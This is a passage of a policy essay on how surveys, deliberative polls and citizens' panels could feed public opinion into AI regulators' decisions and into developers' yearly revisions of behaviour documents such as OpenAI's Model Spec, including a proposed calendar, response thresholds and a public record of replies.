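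Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll about chatbots in 2023, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. An older case better illustrates how far opinion can move and what a regulator can do with the result. Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies in Texas held deliberative polls after the state's regulator required them to consult customers about future power supplies. Across the polls, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The companies took the results into account in their plans, and in 1999 Texas passed a law requiring more renewable power.

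A company that had read only the first questionnaire would have seen an almost evenly divided public. The second showed strong support for a policy that carried a cost. But millions of other Texans had not attended, and presumably about half of them were still unwilling to pay. An informed majority is a reason to adopt a policy, but it doesn't show that the public already accepts it. A developer that changed a default because of such a poll would still have to explain the change to everybody else.

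Deliberation can also move opinion for bad reasons, such as a slanted briefing or a persuasive expert. Pollsters should therefore also survey a control group that doesn't take part. If support rises by 20 points among participants and by 5 points in the control group over the same weeks, the exercise accounts for about 15 points of the rise. To find out whether the briefing was slanted, pollsters could also ask critics of the developer to write a second version, then give it to half of the discussion groups, chosen at random.

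### A panel drawn from the survey

A value-monitoring body has an advantage over other organisers of citizens' assemblies because it already has a random sample of the public and knows what those people think. It could draw a panel of about 40 by lot from recent respondents, so that the panel's views on the question match the public's at the start. Most people decline invitations to give up several weekends, so the staff could compare the survey answers of those who accept and those who decline, and replace members if, for example, nearly everyone who accepted was enthusiastic about AI.

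The panel should not count votes and present the result as public opinion. With 40 people, the margin of error on an evenly split question is about 15 percentage points even in a perfect random sample. Small groups can also be missing altogether. The chance that a randomly drawn panel of $m$ people includes nobody from a group that makes up a share $q$ of the population is

$$(1-q)^m$$

If a panel of 40 is chosen at random, the chance that it includes no one from a group making up 3% of the population is $0.97^{40}$, or about 30%. The organisers should reserve places for people whom a proposal would particularly affect. They should also let members who disagree with a recommendation publish their own statement.

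The survey would measure how many people hold a view, and the panel would work out what a rule based on it should say. Members would receive the results, including the answers of minorities and the share of respondents who were unsure. They would hear from the developer's staff about technical limits and side effects, and from outside critics about what the staff had left out. They could try models that follow different versions of the rule. They might recommend allowing erotica once independent tests showed that age checks kept out a stated proportion of children.

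The monitoring body could then put the proposed wording to a new sample of the public. OpenAI left out this step, which is cheap because it adds only one or two questions to a survey that is already running. If the public rejects a rule that the panel supported, the panel may have learned something that most people don't know, or its views may have moved away from theirs. The developer should see both the panel's result and the survey's.

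### What the public wants from regulators

Regulators need evidence about a different set of choices. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* examined three of these choices in a December 2025 study of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals. Each proposal either promoted innovation or protected safety, relied on government or on the companies themselves, and applied nationally or internationally. Because the researchers varied these features at random, they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

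Safety mattered most to people, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. The gaps in favour of government and of international rules were only about a quarter as large. In many pairs, both proposals had the same aim, which lowers the overall gap. When the aims differed, a 12-point gap implies that people picked the safety proposal about 60% of the time. The same calculation gives about 53% for government and for international rules. Those are small majorities, and a regulator should not describe them as a public demand.

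The averages also conceal differences between countries.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or companies | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference, leaning to safety | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
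| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

The study concludes that regulation does not match what citizens want, especially in the United States, where policy favours innovation and leaves much to the market. The evidence supports this for the general direction of policy, but is weaker on how far Americans would go, because the proposals did not mention any downsides. Someone who prefers safety to innovation in the abstract might feel differently if the safer rule delayed a medical tool by two years. A commercial survey company supplied the respondents, filling quotas for age, gender and education, so the Indian and South African samples probably include too few people without good internet access.

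Two findings are reasons to repeat the survey. Support for safety was strongest among people who see AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally, and those perceptions could change quickly after an accident or a run of good experiences. An elite group with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared less than ordinary respondents about safety relative to innovation, and more about having government in charge. People who send written comments to a regulator are probably more like the elite group, so a regulator relying on those comments may underestimate how much the wider public wants safety.

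### Where recurring evidence could enter regulation

Several formal review processes already have timetables that a survey could match. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models includes plans for a review at least every two years. The International Organization for Standardization reviews each of its standards at least every five years.

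In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act comes close to creating a duty to reply. When a federal agency proposes a rule, it must normally invite comments, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignored a significant one. A monitoring body could submit its results as a comment. The agency could disagree with them, but it would have to explain why. This requirement applies only to formal rules, so an agency that relies on voluntary agreements with developers would not have to respond.

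To be useful in these processes, the body has to ask about the specific decision under consideration. A finding that people prefer safety to innovation is too general for a standards committee to vote on. If the Commission is considering whether to prohibit a certain use of AI at work, the body could describe that use in a module and ask whether employers should be free to adopt it, should need workers' consent, or should not be allowed to adopt it. The body would need about a year's notice, so regulators should publish a list of forthcoming decisions, as the Commission and many American agencies already do for their legislation and rules.

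Survey evidence should have less influence on technical standards. The public can reasonably say how many errors it would tolerate in a medical AI system compared with a doctor, but not how to measure those errors, and a committee should be free to ignore a poll about measurement.

### A yearly procedure for developers

A developer that revises its behaviour document without a fixed schedule can always say that the latest results arrived too late. The monitoring body and the developer should therefore agree on a calendar for results and revisions. OpenAI published new versions of the Model Spec in late October in both 2025 and 2026, so the example below leads up to an October revision.

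| Time of year | What happens |
|---|---|
| November | The body chooses about 20 cases. The developer's staff record which answer their document calls for in each. |
| January to March | The body carries out its survey. |
| Early May | It publishes the results on a date announced a year before. |
| May and June | A citizens' panel considers the issues that passed the threshold. |
| 1 July | The panel publishes its recommendations. |
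| By 29 September | The developer replies in writing. |
| October | The developer publishes its revised document. |
| The following spring | The body tests whether models follow the changes, and asks the public about the new wording. |

The November step replaces the ranking model that OpenAI used in 2025. OpenAI says its staff could interpret the Spec authoritatively, but not for the hundreds of thousands of rankings the exercise required. They could easily do so for 20 cases. If they record their interpretations before fieldwork, they can't reinterpret the Spec afterwards to match the public's answers. Cases where staff disagree about what the Spec requires would also reveal ambiguities in it without a public survey.

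The developer will sometimes have to set a rule outside this calendar, for instance when it releases a new kind of agent in February. It should be free to do so, but should label the rule provisional and submit it to the next survey.

### When to raise an issue

A threshold stops the developer from choosing which results to answer, and stops the body from sending the developer too many trivial requests. One workable rule sends an issue to the panel if at least 55% of all respondents, including those who are unsure, prefer an answer that differs from the one the document calls for. If the public were evenly divided, a survey of 2,000 people, which has a standard error of 1.4 points, would reach 55% by chance less than once in 5,000 surveys. In a year when the body interviews only 1,000 people, the chance would be about one in 200.

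A threshold for the whole public would miss a rule that suits most people and badly harms a few. The body could add a second threshold, set at 60%, for any group that makes up at least a fifth of the sample. The standard error for such a group is about 3.1 points, so false alarms would remain rare even if the staff checked many groups on many questions. A sample this size is too small to give reliable percentages for smaller groups. The panel should therefore be able to take up one or two subjects a year on its own initiative, whatever the figures, as the Belgian council can.

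As with published trends, an issue should have to clear the threshold with two different wordings of the question.

### The written reply

The developer should reply to each recommendation within 90 days by accepting it, accepting it in part, refusing it or deferring it. The reply should name the person or committee that decided, so that critics know whom to address. It should also give a reason specific enough to check. For example, "We can't yet stop a campaign from generating a million tailored messages" is more useful than "safety concerns" because outsiders can ask in two years whether it is still true.

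Deferral needs the strictest rule because it is so easy for a developer. According to OpenAI, many users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first Model Spec came out in May 2024. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI still described itself as exploring how to provide one. There may have been good reasons for the delay, given what could go wrong. But a developer that defers a decision should have to give a date for making it, and a second deferral should count as a refusal and require the same explanation as one.

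Developers might accept such a procedure because it only requires them to answer and leaves the final decision to them. Refusing with good reasons may also harm their reputation less than silence. The procedure would help their staff too. OpenAI was pleasantly surprised by how often colleagues reached real consensus on the Model Spec once they had written down the trade-offs precisely, and a duty to answer would force developers to write down such trade-offs in public.

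### How a public record exposes symbolic consultation

A consultation is symbolic if the organiser would have made the same decisions without it. Outsiders can rarely prove this about a single decision, but a record kept over several years would make symbolic consultation hard to hide. The first entries in such a record, from the 2025 consultation, would be as follows.

| Proposal | Outcome by October 2025 | Reason given | What is still missing |
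|---|---|---|---|
| Allow political content for broad audiences, whatever its subject | Adopted | Clarifies an existing rule | Tests of models before and after |
| Allow political content tailored to individuals | Refused | Risk of targeting people on a large scale | What evidence would change the decision |
| Let models write erotica for adults | Deferred | Needs more research and product work | A date |
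| Recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent | In the text | None given | Whether the consultation had any part in it |

Under the October 2025 Model Spec, models should respond supportively to indirect expressions of suicidal intent, as the researcher had concluded participants would want. The consultation may have led to this passage, but OpenAI had other strong reasons to write it, and the Spec doesn't attribute it to the participants. Without a record of who proposed what, readers can't tell whether the consultation influenced the passage, and OpenAI can't get credit if it did.

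The share of recommendations that a developer accepts is a poor measure of its sincerity. Suppose it accepts eight out of ten. If six of the eight were already in its draft for the next version and one only tidied up the wording, the public has changed one rule. The developer could give its current draft to the body's auditor before the survey results come out, and the auditor would later publish how many accepted changes were new. The record should also distinguish clarifications from changes of principle, as OpenAI did internally in 2025.

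Revising a document does not guarantee that models will behave differently, either. OpenAI acknowledges that training may lag behind the Model Spec and can even teach models behaviour that conflicts with it, and has published a set of tests for this. The monitoring body could run its own survey cases on each new model and add the results to the record, so that an accepted recommendation counts as carried out only when models follow it.

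Some of the necessary material is already public. OpenAI keeps the versions of its Model Spec in an open repository, where anyone can compare the wording. But this doesn't show why a sentence changed, and OpenAI announced in February 2025 that it would no longer write a post about every update.

A developer can adopt few of the public's proposals and still be acting in good faith, because the public may already agree with most of the document and some popular proposals should be refused. A developer that accepts every proposal deserves suspicion, since it may have limited the survey to easy questions. The signs of bad faith to look for are repeated deferrals, reasons that stay the same after the facts behind them have changed, and subjects that never reach the survey. Keeping subjects out is the easiest way to make a consultation symbolic, because a developer that controls the questions never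 has to reject an answer. The body and its panel should therefore choose the cases, with the developer limited to suggesting some.

A developer may refuse to take part, or stop replying after a bad year. The body should then keep comparing the developer's document with the survey results, and record "no reply" after 90 days. A regulator could go further and require a reply while leaving its content to the developer. The Belgian parliament imposed essentially the same duty on itself.
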